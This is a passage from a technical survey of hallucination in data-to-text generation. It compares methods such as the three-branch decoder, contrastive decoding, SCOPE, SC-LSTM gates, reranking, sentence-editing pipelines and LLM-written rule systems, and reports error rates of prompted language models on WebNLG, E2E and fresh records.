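M is the highest such count for that entry, and words with a count below m, set at 5, score zero. The program averages the scores within each short statement, so all its words get the same label, and marks them as unsupported if the average is 0.4 or lower. On 300 sentences that people had also labelled, 80.6% of the words it marked were unsupported, but it found only 59.8% of the unsupported words.

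The generator has three decoder branches, for content, hallucination and fluency. At each step, it combines their states in a weighted sum:

d = ω_c d_c + ω_h d_h + ω_f d_f

One training sentence reads "Giuseppe Mariani was an Italian art director", but the table does not support "Italian". When the model trains on that word, the hallucination branch has a weight of 0.5 and the content branch has a weight of 0. For supported words, the two weights are swapped. The fluency branch always has a weight of 0.5. At generation time, developers set the weights, and the researchers chose 0.4 for content, 0.1 for hallucination and 0.5 for fluency.

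They compared this model with several others on WikiBio. The filtered model was trained on reference texts with the unsupported words deleted. The hierarchical model, an earlier system, had the best BLEU score.

| Source of the text | Unsupported words | BLEU (× 100) | PARENT precision / recall | Words per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference texts | 23.82% | – | – | 19.2 |
| Hierarchical model | 10.10% | 45.1 | 75.1 / 46.0 | 16.8 |
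| Standard model | 4.20% | 41.8 | 79.8 / 45.0 | 13.8 |
| Three-branch model | 1.43% | 41.6 | 79.0 / 46.4 | 14.6 |
| Filtered model | 0.74% | 34.7 | 80.9 / 42.5 | 12.0 |

The filtered model has the lowest share of unsupported words, but its low recall shows that it achieves this by omitting facts from the table. Given the date of birth and three occupations of the scholar Wayne R. Dynes, it wrote only that Dynes "is a professor". The three-branch model has almost twice the share of unsupported words but covers more of the table than any other system.

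The three-branch model produces unsupported words at a third of the standard model's rate, but its PARENT precision is slightly lower, which also raises a doubt about the reported drop. The program that measured this rate also labelled the training words, and it misses about 40% of unsupported words in human-written text. A model trained on its labels could learn to avoid the errors the program detects and still make others.

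Human ratings are therefore the better evidence. Sixteen annotators judged 300 tables with their texts:

| Source of the text | Factual | Fluent or mostly fluent | Table cells covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference texts | 32.0% | 98.7% | 4.47 |
| Hierarchical model | 55.0% | 97.4% | 4.45 |
| Three-branch model | 76.6% | 99.6% | 4.46 |
| Filtered model | 86.1% | 93.5% | 4.07 |

The three-branch model covered as many facts as the hierarchical model in fewer words, and far more of its sentences were fully factual. But nearly a quarter of its sentences still contained an error, even though its word-level error rate was only 1.43%. For example, it called Dynes American, although the infobox lists no nationality. The annotators did not rate the standard model, so we cannot tell from their ratings how much the three branches improved on it.

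Developers can change the balance between precision and recall without retraining. On the development data, setting the hallucination branch to zero raised precision from 79.0 to 80.4 and lowered recall from 46.4 to 45.0. A business that would rather omit a fact than publish a false one might prefer that setting.

In a harder test, the researchers trained the models on ToTTo's original, uncorrected sentences. Annotators judged 55.9% of the three-branch model's texts factual, compared with 50.0% for the filtered model and 20.6% for the standard one. The filtered model had learned from broken sentences, and only 8.8% of its texts were fully fluent, compared with 50.0% for the three-branch model. Judging by the percentages, the sample was probably only about 34 texts, too few to show which of the two best models was more factual.

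### Does the explanation hold for large language models?

One way to test the explanation in language models is to examine attention weights, which measure how strongly each prediction draws on earlier tokens. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) examined long summaries. In most of the models, attention moved towards the text already written as the output grew, and more attention to that text went with more hallucination. *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (2026) similarly found that, in structured software reports, the steps for reproducing a fault received less attention than other sections and were more prone to hallucination. Both findings are correlations, and neither study shows that shifting attention back to the source would prevent the errors.

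Results on data-to-text outputs are less clear. In *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, Ogasa and Arase (2025) trained detectors to find invented words in the *RAGTruth* collection. Their detector measured how attention was distributed among the output tokens and reached an F-score of about 55%, compared with 50% for a language model trained directly on the task. Lookback Lens, an older detector, had an F-score below 1%, even though it uses the ratio of attention on the input to attention on the new text, which is close to what should matter under the language-prior account.

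That failure does not refute the account. Lookback Lens marked almost nothing as hallucinated, which Ogasa and Arase attribute to the rarity of invented words. They also took the attention weights from a model reading the texts, not the models that wrote them, because they could not access the internal states of some of those models.

*TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) divides each token's probability among seven sources, including the supplied text, the user's question, earlier output and the feed-forward layers, which hold much of what a model learned in training. In Llama 2 and Mistral, a response was more likely to contain hallucinations if the supplied text contributed little to its nouns. In Llama 3, the contribution to prepositions mattered most. A large contribution from the final normalisation step to numbers suggested hallucination in the smaller of two Llama 2 models but accuracy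 in the larger one. Low reliance on the supplied text is therefore a useful warning sign, but its form varies between models.

A large language model's stored knowledge also competes with the data. *InterpDetect* (2025) summarises earlier work in which late layers added too much of this knowledge while attention gave too little weight to the supplied text. *LUMINA* (2025) bases a detector on the same idea but calls it a conjecture.

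Diffusion models offer another test of whether writing from left to right causes inventions, because they do not have to commit to "with a" before choosing what follows. If it were the main cause, they should avoid most inventions. In *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation*, LLaDA more often stayed on topic but replaced individual names, while the left-to-right models tended to wander from the table. The order of writing may therefore affect the kind of error. But LLaDA was newer and much larger than the models it was compared with, so the study cannot isolate the effect of order.

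### Contrasting predictions with and without the data

If the language prior is too strong, a decoder could estimate it and subtract some of it. Context-aware decoding runs a language model twice at each step, once with the data and once without, and scores each token by

log P(y | x, w) + α [log P(y | x, w) − log P(y | w)]

*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) notes that this method doubles the computation. In terms of Bayes' rule, the method raises the fit with the data to the power 1 + α. In the Cotto example, setting α = 1 reduces the factor from 0.1 to 0.01, which lowers the chance of an invented price or rating from 83% to 33%.

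On real data-to-text tasks, the gain almost disappeared. In *SCOPE*, Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 on four datasets, the fourth of which, FeTaQA, consists of questions about tables. They then applied several remedies, including one from *Critic-Driven Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in Data-to-text Generation* (2023) that uses a classifier to check the unfinished text against the data at each step. The scores come from Dušek and Kasner's entailment test.

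| Method (Llama 2, 7 billion parameters) | ToTTo | E2E | WebNLG | FeTaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 46.4 | 92.6 | 79.4 | 39.1 |
| With context-aware decoding | 46.3 | 92.7 | 79.6 | 39.7 |
| With critic-driven decoding | 46.2 | 92.7 | 79.5 | 39.1 |
| SCOPE | 51.9 | 94.6 | 83.4 | 43.0 |

GPT-4 judged 82 to 93% of the outputs from context-aware decoding to be equal in faithfulness to those from ordinary training. But the method helped with summaries of medical papers, and Duong and colleagues suspect that it suits summarisation better than tasks that need more specialised training.

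Learned correlations could be another reason. Contrastive decoding boosts any word that the data make more likely, even if the data don't support it. If a model has learned to mention wine when the input includes food[French], "wine" will be more probable with the data than without, and contrastive decoding will make this invented detail even more likely.

SCOPE, the method that Duong and colleagues propose, changes the training instead. It first trains a model on half the data. For the other half, it writes deliberately unfaithful texts by drawing each token from the mixture

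(1 − α) P_trained(y | x, w) + α P_general(y | w)

P_general comes from the original language model, which has no access to the data, so about a fraction α of the tokens in the unfaithful text come from habit alone. A second round of training teaches the model to prefer the human reference to this text. The best values of α were between 0.4 and 0.6. Lower values made the two texts too similar, and the model began to repeat itself, while higher values made them so easy to tell apart that it learned little.

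Five people compared the outputs of SCOPE and ordinary training on 125 ToTTo examples. They judged SCOPE's output more faithful in 40% of cases, less faithful in 15%, and tied in the rest. On E2E, SCOPE lowered a larger Llama 2 model's score from 93.4 to 91.6. But in most tests, models improved after being trained against errors that imitate a language prior. This is some of the best evidence that the prior contributes to unfaithful text.

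More recent work makes the contrast itself more precise. Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, point out that removing a passage from a prompt usually means changing the instruction that refers to it too. They separate the two by swapping in another example's passage (E) or an instruction to ignore the passage (D). If ℓ is a token's log-probability under the full prompt, its score is

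ℓ + γ_D (ℓ − ℓ_D) + γ_E (ℓ − ℓ_E)

In one experiment, six language models answered questions about text passages, some of which contradicted what the models had learned. Swapping the passage lowered the log-probability of the models' answers far more than reversing the instruction did, with a median ratio of 22. So the supplied text strongly affects these models' output, even though they sometimes ignore it at a crucial word.

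On the contradictory passages, the new method scored 7.2 points higher than ordinary sampling, and context-aware decoding scored 7.8 points higher. On ordinary passages, context-aware decoding lost 2.1 points, while the new method gained 0.8. Lee and colleagues did not test tables, but one of their experiments resembles the problem of Cotto's missing price. In that experiment, the passage did not contain the answer, and they instructed the models to reply "unknown" in such cases. The models did so 44% of the time with ordinary sampling and 50% with the new method.

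## Can a generator be made to plan its content or check its own output?

Adjusting the probabilities of words makes an invented detail less likely but does not rule it out, so developers have also tried to control which facts a text expresses. These controls range from ones that only steer the network to ones that fix nearly every word in advance. Stricter controls usually prevent more inventions, but they take more work to build or make the texts more repetitive.

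### Keeping track of what remains to be said

*Semantically Conditioned LSTM-based Natural Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Wen, Gašić and colleagues, 2015) introduces the semantically conditioned LSTM (SC-LSTM), a neural generator built to describe restaurants and hotels in San Francisco. An ordinary LSTM (long short-term memory) writes one token at a time and carries a memory of the text so far. The SC-LSTM also carries a kind of checklist, a vector d with an entry for each possible slot value. An entry starts at 1 if the value is in the input and at 0 if it is not.

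At each step, the network updates this vector:

rₜ = σ(W₁wₜ + αW₂hₜ₋₁)

dₜ = rₜ ⊙ dₜ₋₁

Here wₜ is the latest token, hₜ₋₁ represents the text before it, and α is a constant. Training sets the weights W₁ and W₂ to capture which words and phrases express which slots. The function σ keeps each value in rₜ between 0 and 1. Each value is a "gate" for one entry in d, and ⊙ multiplies each entry by its gate. A gate near 1 leaves the entry almost unchanged, and a gate near 0 almost erases it. The network then adds tanh(W₃dₜ) to its memory, so the values that remain in d influence the next word.

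Some made-up values for Cotto show how the text uses up the vector:

| Text so far | Cotto | coffee shop | near The Bakers | low price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Cotto" | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Cotto is a coffee shop" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Cotto is a coffee shop near The Bakers" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Training penalises the length of the final vector, which is 0.17 for the complete sentence but would be 1.01 if the text stopped after "coffee shop". Another penalty discourages the network from closing several gates in one step.

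The gates make omissions and repetitions less likely but don't rule them out, and they give little protection against additions. If the input doesn't include a low price, the entry for it starts at 0, and multiplication cannot raise it. The vector therefore does not prompt the network to mention a price. But the rest of the network can still produce "with a low price range" from patterns learned in training, and this would not increase the length of the final vector.

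On the San Francisco data, the gates worked well:

| Generator | Slot error rate, restaurants | Slot error rate, hotels |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM without gates | 1.79% | 1.93% |
| LSTM with handwritten gate rules | 0.63% | 1.53% |
| SC-LSTM | 0.62% | 0.78% |
| SC-LSTM with two layers | 0.46% | 0.41% |
| Handwritten generator | 0% | 0% |

Each neural system generated 20 candidates for an input and kept the best five, so these rates reflect the ranking as well as the gates. They also count only missing and surplus placeholders, so they exclude errors in yes-or-no slots, such as whether a restaurant admits children, and invented details, such as a terrace.

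The inputs were also simple, averaging about two slots. On the original E2E data, Dušek and colleagues measured an error rate of 31.51% for the SC-LSTM, with 18.90% of slots missing, 9.79% wrong and 2.79% added. They suspect a shortage of placeholders, which would help explain the errors. In the San Francisco data, a gate often had to recognise only a placeholder, whereas in E2E it has to learn that "cheap" and "less than £20" can use up the same slot.

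This is probably not the whole explanation. ZHAW2, an entry in the E2E challenge, used the same kind of gates and had placeholders only for the name and the landmark, yet the organisers' script found no errors in 76% of its texts. Implementation details may therefore matter too. For example, Dušek and colleagues started from random word representations because those supplied with the SC-LSTM covered only about half of the E2E vocabulary.

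### Choosing among candidates

A reranker lets the network write freely and checks the results afterwards. TGen keeps ten candidates from its beam search. A second network, trained as a classifier, reads each candidate and predicts which slot values it expresses. TGen then penalises every mismatch with the input. In simplified form, the score is

score = log P(text | input) − λ × (number of mismatches)

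where λ is large enough for a mismatch to outweigh ordinary differences in probability. With λ = 10 and made-up probabilities, three candidates for Cotto would score as follows:

| Candidate | log P | Mismatches | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cotto is a coffee shop with a low price range", then the correct location | −5.0 | 1 (added price) | −15.0 |
| "Cotto is a place near The Bakers." | −5.3 | 1 (missing venue type) | −15.3 |
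| "Cotto is a coffee shop near The Bakers." | −5.6 | 0 | −5.6 |

The text with the invented price is the most probable, but the accurate text wins after the penalty.

Now suppose the beam also contains "Cotto is a coffee shop near The Bakers, with a sunny terrace", with a log probability of −5.5. A slot classifier can detect only invented details that are covered by its list of slots. This one has no slot for terraces, so it finds no mismatch, and the candidate ranks above the accurate one.

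The Slug system checks candidates with a slot aligner, which looks for words and phrases that express each slot. These words and phrases come from the training data and WordNet, a database of related words. The Harv system uses the decoder's attention instead of a separate checker. It adds up the attention the decoder gave each input token and penalises totals above 1, which suggest repetition.

Reranking also fails if every candidate contains an error. TGen invented a price for Cotto despite having a reranker, so either all ten candidates were faulty or the classifier misjudged them. We can't tell which from a single output, but the cleaning experiment by Dušek and colleagues suggests that both problems are common. When the evaluation script chose among the candidates instead of the classifier, the error rate was still 1.80%, because for some inputs every candidate contained an error. The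 classifier's mistakes account for the rest of TGen's usual 4.27%.

Nearly all of these errors were omissions. For additions alone, the classifier's training data made a large difference. The table gives added slots as a percentage of the slots in the cleaned test inputs:

| Training data | No reranker | TGen's classifier | Script as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
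| Cleaned | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

TGen's classifier did not reduce additions with the original data, but it removed more than half of them after the data was cleaned. A likely reason for the initial failure is that the classifier learned from the same faulty pairs as the generator. If many training texts mention a price that their inputs lack, the classifier is trained on contradictory examples of what "low price range" means.

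DataTuner, which Harkous, Groves and Saffari introduced in 2020, uses a broader check. A fine-tuned language model generates candidate texts, and a semantic fidelity classifier uses the data to label each one as accurate or as containing an omission, a repetition, an invention or a wrong value. The developers created faulty training examples by damaging accurate ones, for instance by inserting a sentence from another text. Because the classifier has no fixed list of slots, it could in principle reject the sunny terrace. But a stray sentence is easier to detect than a plausible invented phrase, so the classifier may perform well on artificial errors and still miss real ones.

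### Revising a draft

Unlike a reranker, which has to choose from the texts it receives, a system that revises its drafts can write a new one. *LLM driven Text-to-Table Generation through Sub-Tasks Guidance and Iterative Refinement* (2025) applies revision to the reverse task of turning a passage into a table. A large language model drafts the table, reviews it for missing information, content that the passage does not support, and layout faults, then revises it using its own feedback. The prompt can add review criteria for a particular subject. The model can also review one cell at a time, since errors may be easier to find that way.

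A model could check a restaurant description one phrase at a time. It would delete "with a low price range", for example, if no input fact supported it. This is harder than checking a table because a sentence has no cells to separate one claim from the next.

Revision can fix only the errors that the reviewer finds. If a reviewer catches 60% of inventions, 40% remain after one round. A second, independent reviewer with the same success rate would reduce this to 16%. A second round with the same model would probably remove fewer, because the model may miss the same errors again. Plausible additions are the most likely to survive, since the language-model judges in Priyanka and colleagues' study missed nearly all of them. A revision can also introduce new errors, so the system has to check the new text too. A developer could limit the number of rounds and use a plain template if no draft passes.

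### Placeholders, copying and constrained decoding

Structural controls limit what the network can write. With delexicalisation, the network writes a placeholder and a program inserts the value. A copy mechanism lets the network copy a token from the input at each step instead of choosing one from its vocabulary. Placeholders guarantee that a name appears exactly as in the data, and copying makes this likely. Neither method guarantees that the name has the right role in the sentence or stops the network from adding an invented detail, such as "with a low price range", in ordinary words.

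Placeholders for every value would make invented values easy to catch. If the network wrote a price placeholder for Cotto, the program would have no price to insert and could reject the text. Among the E2E entries that learned from data, TR1 came closest to this, with placeholders for the price range and customer rating as well as the name and landmark. The script found no additions in TR1's texts, although 52% had omissions. But it also found none in the output of Zhang, which used no placeholders, so placeholders may not explain TR1's lack of additions.

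Many values do not suit placeholders. As Dušek and colleagues point out, a text may express "riverside" as "near the river", and a yes-or-no slot such as familyFriendly has no value to insert. Inserted values can also cause grammatical errors, so Slug distinguishes between values that need "a" and values that need "an". Dušek and colleagues still recommend placeholders for names in narrow domains.

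Constrained decoding controls the structure of the whole text. Balakrishnan, Rao and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Decoding for Neural NLG from Compositional Representations in Task-Oriented Dialogue*, turned the E2E inputs into trees. The upper levels of a tree contain the purposes of parts of the text, such as informing, contrasting or recommending, and the slots are below them. The reference texts contain matching brackets, which the network learns to write along with the words. The target for Cotto might look like this:

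(inform (name Cotto) is a (eatType coffee shop) near (near The Bakers))

During decoding, a program blocks every bracket that does not fit the tree. The network cannot open a price bracket, because the tree for Cotto has none, and it cannot close the outer bracket before it has opened all three slots. This guarantees that the brackets match the plan, but it does not constrain the words between them. The network could still write "pub" inside the venue bracket, or mention a low price outside any slot. Such errors should be less common if the training texts consistently put prices in price brackets. The method also needs a plan for every input. Balakrishnan and colleagues derived the purposes automatically from the reference texts, but a system in use has no reference text, so it must get its plan from another source.

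### Pipelines that only edit sentences

Another way to limit a neural network is to give it true sentences and let it only edit them. Kasner and Dušek (2022), in *Neural Pipeline for Zero-Shot Data-to-Text Generation*, divide the work into four steps:

1. A handwritten template turns each fact into a simple sentence, such as "Cotto is a coffee shop."
2. A neural model puts the sentences in a sensible order.
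3. A second model decides which neighbouring sentences belong together.
4. A third model merges those sentences and replaces repeated names with pronouns.

The templates can be clumsy because the last model is supposed to smooth them out. Each type of fact has one template, so E2E needs eight and WebNLG needs 354.

Kasner and Dušek trained their pipeline on 934,000 opening paragraphs from Wikipedia rather than on restaurant descriptions, so its models cannot pick up the crowd workers' habit of adding unlisted details. Other models split the paragraphs' sentences into simpler ones and replaced pronouns with names, and the pipeline learns to reverse these changes. A stricter version of the training set keeps only the 714,000 examples in which, according to an entailment model, the simple sentences and the original paragraph have the same content.

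The results below are from Dušek (2023), *Robust Data-to-text Generation with Pretrained Language Models*. "Hallucination" here includes contradictions as well as additions. In the one-step version, a single model handles ordering, grouping and merging.

| System | E2E: omissions per fact | E2E: hallucinations per text | WebNLG: omissions per fact | WebNLG: hallucinations per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
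| Older neural system | 0.016 | 0.083 | 0.237 | 0.202 |
| Template sentences alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One-step editing | 0.009 | 0.122 | 0.071 | 0.204 |
| Full pipeline | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.051 | 0.148 |

These figures probably come from an entailment test that compares outputs with template sentences, so the zeros for the templates partly result from the test's design. Even so, the difference between the two editing systems is good evidence that planning helps. On E2E, separate steps for ordering and grouping reduced hallucinations from about 12 in 100 texts to one in 1,000, with some loss of fluency. The pipeline's BLEU score on E2E was 36.0, compared with 40.7 for the older neural system and 24.2 for the templates alone.

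WebNLG was harder because its facts often concern several subjects. In one of Dušek's examples, the template sentences include "Alfa Romeo 164 was assembled in Italy" and "Italy's capital is Rome". The pipeline merged them into "Alfa Romeo 164 was assembled in Italy's capital, Rome", which places the assembly in Rome without support from the data. In another, the data list Juan Perón as a member of the Labour Party, but the output discusses the politician Alberto Teisaire and continues "He belongs to the Labour Party Argentina", so the membership appears to be Teisaire's. Every word in these errors comes from the input, and they are rare in E2E because all the facts in an input describe the same restaurant.

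Writing hundreds of templates takes time, so Dušek and colleagues trained BART to turn single facts into sentences. Crowd workers wrote the training examples, which covered about 1,500 types of relation. When this model replaced the templates, the pipeline's hallucinations on WebNLG rose only slightly, from 0.148 to 0.166 per text. But the first step can now produce false sentences. Given a triple in which Yousra Matine's "sport country" is Morocco, a model wrote that Matine was born there, although the triple means that Matine plays for Morocco.

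### Handwritten templates

A template system generates only what its author wrote it to generate, which helps explain TUDA's perfect score by the script's count in the E2E challenge. Its output can still be wrong if the data are wrong or the author misunderstands an attribute.

The price is repetition. Dušek and colleagues measured the variety of the E2E outputs after removing restaurant names, and compared them with one randomly chosen human text for each input:

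| Source of the texts | Different tokens | Different three-token sequences | Fully correct by the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human texts | 542 | 5,166 | – |
| Adapt, neural | 455 | 3,567 | 50% |
| TR2, templates from training texts | 399 | 4,687 | 66% |
| TGen, neural | 83 | 597 | 79% |
| TUDA, handwritten templates | 57 | 143 | 100% |

TUDA had the least varied output of all the systems. That hardly matters if each customer reads one description, but regular users of a voice assistant would notice. Wen and colleagues describe talking to such generators as tedious. They also note that their own handwritten generator took a long time to develop, and that rules are hard to extend to many subjects. The eight E2E attributes are manageable, but each new type of fact needs new wording, and someone has to keep the rules consistent.

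TR2 and FORGe3 avoided this work by extracting templates from the human descriptions. Their output was much more varied, but it also repeated errors from those descriptions. If a worker wrote "in the city centre" about a restaurant that the data place by the riverside, a program that replaces matching values with gaps would find no match for "city centre" and keep it as fixed text. Every text made from that template would then say that the restaurant was in the city centre. The script found additions in 11% of TR2's texts, more than for most of the neural systems. A template-based system is therefore not guaranteed to be accurate unless someone has checked its templates. These errors are easy to correct, because removing one phrase from a template corrects every text that uses it.

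### Rules written by language models

Large language models can now write the code for a rule-based generator. The finished program produces text without a neural network, so any invented detail has to come from the code or the data. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, Warczyński, Lango and Dušek (2025) gave Meta's Llama 3 a set of WebNLG triples with its reference text and asked for Python code that would produce the text. They ran the code, and if the output differed from the reference by more than a few characters, the model had two chances to correct the code before starting again. If the second attempt also failed, the procedure skipped the example.

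This produced 3,408 rules. Llama also generated new triples and reference texts to cover unfamiliar combinations of facts, and wrote about 110,000 more rules from them. These rules barely changed the automatic scores.

Lango and Dušek (2025), in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, did without human reference texts. Their system divides the programming among several language-model agents, which are copies of a model with different instructions:

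1. One agent writes sample inputs and outputs until there are at least three tests for each type of relation.
2. A second designs the program and lists the functions it needs.
3. A third writes the functions one by one.
4. The program runs on the tests, and a language model judges whether each output states all the facts and nothing else.
5. Another agent examines the failures and decides whether to rewrite some functions or redesign the whole program.

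The cycle ends when the program passes every test or after 25 rounds, or 10 for the version that used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. This method also checks and revises drafts, but the drafts are code and the revision happens before the system is in use.

Experts checked samples of WebNLG texts in both studies. A minor hallucination is an error such as a misspelt name, and a major one is an unsupported fact.

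| Study and system | Minor hallucinations | Major hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warczyński and colleagues, 75 inputs: | | | |
| Rules written by Llama 3 | 4% | 13% | 8% |
| Llama 3 writing the texts itself | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| BART trained on WebNLG | 20% | 33% | 19% |
| Lango and Dušek, 100 inputs: | | | |
| Rules written by GPT-4.1 agents | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama 3.3 writing the texts itself | 7% | 5% | 6% |
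| BART trained on WebNLG | 22% | 40% | 25% |

The first set of rules produced fewer major hallucinations than BART but more than Llama 3 did when it wrote the texts itself. Warczyński and colleagues suspect that errors accumulated, because some rules imitate reference texts that Llama had written, which may contain unsupported facts. Llama may also have seen WebNLG texts during training, which would make its direct output look better. With only 75 inputs, 13% and 7% are about ten texts and five, so the difference could be due to chance.

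The second result is more impressive, but finding no hallucinations in 100 texts is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Lango and Dušek also had Llama 3.3 judge the outputs for four larger test sets. The table shows the percentage of texts that it judged to contain unsupported facts:

| Test data | Llama 3.3 writing the texts itself | Rules by GPT-4.1 | Rules by Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
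| WebNLG | 4.4% | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| True facts | 2.7% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| Facts with the names swapped | 20.9% | 6.9% | 5.4% |
| Facts about fictional subjects | 1.8% | 3.6% | 3.0% |

The rules had their largest advantage on facts with swapped names. A language model may replace a false fact with the true one it learned in training, but a Python program inserts whatever value it receives. On the other test sets the differences were small, and Llama did better than both sets of rules on fictional subjects. The GPT-4.1 rules also omitted facts more often than Llama did on all four sets.

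The judge's figures are weaker evidence than the experts' ratings, because Llama 3.3 judged its own texts and had also decided which outputs passed the tests while the agents were writing the rules. The agents therefore kept revising the programs until their outputs passed the tests of the same model that later scored them.

The programs average 168 lines and people can read them, so a developer can find the line that produced an invented phrase and delete it, which isn't possible with a neural model. Two software engineers were shown 25 outputs, each with one word highlighted, and took 9.6 seconds on average to find the line of code responsible. They also corrected every omission that the experts had found, almost always within five minutes. In the earlier study, a programmer took about three minutes to correct each of five hallucinations.

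The programs can still fail on data that differ from what the agents saw. Programs written for WebNLG sometimes crashed on the other test sets, which format dates differently. The programs also depend on each relation keeping the same meaning, so a new type of fact requires new code and new tests.

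## Do today's large language models still invent details?

A developer can generate text without programming by giving a large language model the record and a short instruction. This requires no reference texts collected for the task, so stored knowledge is now a likelier source of invented details than noisy training pairs. A model trained on much of the web has processed text about real phones, cities and battles, and it can fill a gap in the record from memory or replace a value that conflicts with what it learned.

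Axelsson and Skantze (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs*, had GPT-3.5 describe sets of triples. The texts were very likely to contain something that was not in the triples, and the model's knowledge of a subject affected how often it misstated or omitted facts. Axelsson and Skantze expected larger models to fix some of GPT-3.5's weaknesses, but doubted that size alone would stop the additions, since a larger model can still connect the input with what it has memorised.

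### Open models on fresh data

In *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, Kasner and Dušek (2024) built Quintd, a tool that downloads new records from public sources, to avoid testing models on data they might have seen in training. Between November 2023 and January 2024 they collected 100 test records for each of five tasks: weather forecasts, phone descriptions, ice hockey reports, captions for health charts, and short descriptions of entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Kasner and colleagues later used the same tool for their comparison of human and machine annotators.

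The 2024 study tested three open models with 7 billion parameters each, and GPT-3.5 for comparison. Each model was prompted to write a short paragraph without adding any information. A hundred crowd workers and GPT-4 marked the errors. Their instructions illustrate the error categories with a record for the Nokia 3310 phone, which lists three colours and a display of 320 by 240 pixels. "Produced in Finland" is not checkable, because the record gives no country. A "320x320 display" is incorrect. "Available in black color" is misleading, because it suggests the phone comes in no other colours. A fourth category covers all other errors, such as irrelevant remarks.

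The table gives the percentage of outputs with at least one error, as marked by the crowd workers and by GPT-4.

| Model | Any error: workers / GPT-4 | Incorrect | Not checkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 86 / 94 | 53 / 80 | 57 / 45 |
| Mistral | 81 / 93 | 54 / 80 | 50 / 32 |
| Zephyr | 76 / 89 | 47 / 78 | 42 / 25 |
| GPT-3.5 | 61 / 76 | 38 / 65 | 29 / 20 |

Even the best open model put unsupported statements in between a quarter and two fifths of its texts, depending on who counted them. Kasner and Dušek concluded that prompted models made too many errors for practical use.

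Error counts varied widely with the type of record. Descriptions of Wikidata entries, which had only two to ten facts each, averaged 1.01 unsupported statements and 0.11 contradictions by the workers' count. Weather forecasts averaged more than eight errors. A model has little to get wrong in a short record but plenty of room to add background, and it is more likely to misread a long one. One Llama 2 forecast included the claim that "the rain will last for 3 hours". The weather service reports in three-hour steps, so the model probably mistook the reporting interval for the duration of the rain.

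Some invented details came from missing information that a developer can supply. If a record gave a number without a unit, the models guessed the unit, which is risky for a wind speed that could be in metres per second or kilometres per hour. Kasner and Dušek therefore added units before the final test. They also tried putting a sample text in the prompt without the data it described, but the models then used names from the sample in texts about other things.

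The workers and GPT-4 agreed more about overall error levels than about individual words. Each marked about 21% of the words, but they overlapped on only about 6% of the words. Their average error counts for the five domains had a correlation of 0.93.

### Newer models on the same records

In 2026, Song and colleagues ran newer models on the same test records, with GPT-5.1 as the main judge. The table shows the average number of errors of all kinds per output.

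| Model | Wikidata | Ice hockey | Weather | Phones | Health charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 1.05 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 32B, prompted | 0.45 | 0.63 | 2.53 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3 8B, prompted | 0.27 | 0.59 | 3.37 | 1.17 | 1.20 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, prompted | 0.74 | 1.38 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 2.11 |
| Qwen3 32B, trained on WebNLG | 0.09 | 0.02 | 1.86 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, trained on WebNLG | 0.37 | 1.49 | 16.66 | 2.16 | 2.61 |
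| Qwen3 1.7B, trained on a larger model's texts | 0.10 | 0.03 | 4.47 | 0.87 | 0.36 |

GPT-4.1 averages 0.57 errors across the five domains, as counted by GPT-5.1. In the 2024 test, GPT-3.5 averaged 1.4 errors by the workers' count and 2.4 by GPT-4's. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the judges differed, but GPT-5.1 was not simply lenient, since it found an average of six errors per forecast from the smallest Qwen model.

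Larger models usually made fewer errors, with exceptions. The prompted 8B model (8 billion parameters) did better than the 32B one on Wikidata entries and slightly better on ice hockey. GPT-4.1 did worst on phones, where the prompted 32B model made less than half as many errors. Further training on WebNLG helped the 32B model on everything except phones, but made the 1.7B model worse on everything except Wikidata entries, which most resemble WebNLG. Song and colleagues suspect that the prompted 32B model did well on phones because it had already learned a lot about them. If so, stored knowledge can also help a model interpret a record correctly.

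The last row of the table shows the effect of distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's output. The 32B model trained on WebNLG wrote texts for 100 development records per domain and for many smaller or slightly altered versions of them, and the 1.7B model then trained on these texts. The small model's unsupported statements fell from 0.53 per output to 0.05, but it still averaged 1.13 contradictions, so distillation worked much better against unsupported statements than against contradictions. Its texts also covered more of the data than those of the other two 1.7B versions, so the improvement didn't come from writing less.

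Noisy references may again cause errors when a developer trains a model further. Song and colleagues compared three datasets for training the 32B model, and WebNLG gave the best balance of accuracy and coverage. Training on E2E led to much lower coverage, as one would expect, since its restaurant texts often leave facts out. Training on a dataset with automatically constructed references led to lower accuracy and coverage than training on WebNLG in most domains.

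Three people also checked 240 of the outputs. They agreed well on which texts contained incorrect facts, but much less on unsupported or misleading statements. The counts of invented details are therefore less certain than the counts of contradictions.

### Triples that contradict what a model has learned

These tests used real data, which rarely contradict what a model has learned. Kochelka and colleagues created such conflicts on purpose. A language model produced their triples from questions that Czech and Slovak speakers had written about local subjects, together with the answers. Most of the true inputs have two altered versions, a counterfactual one with swapped names, places and dates, and a fictional one with made-up replacements. The full set has 2,847 inputs, each with one to nine triples.

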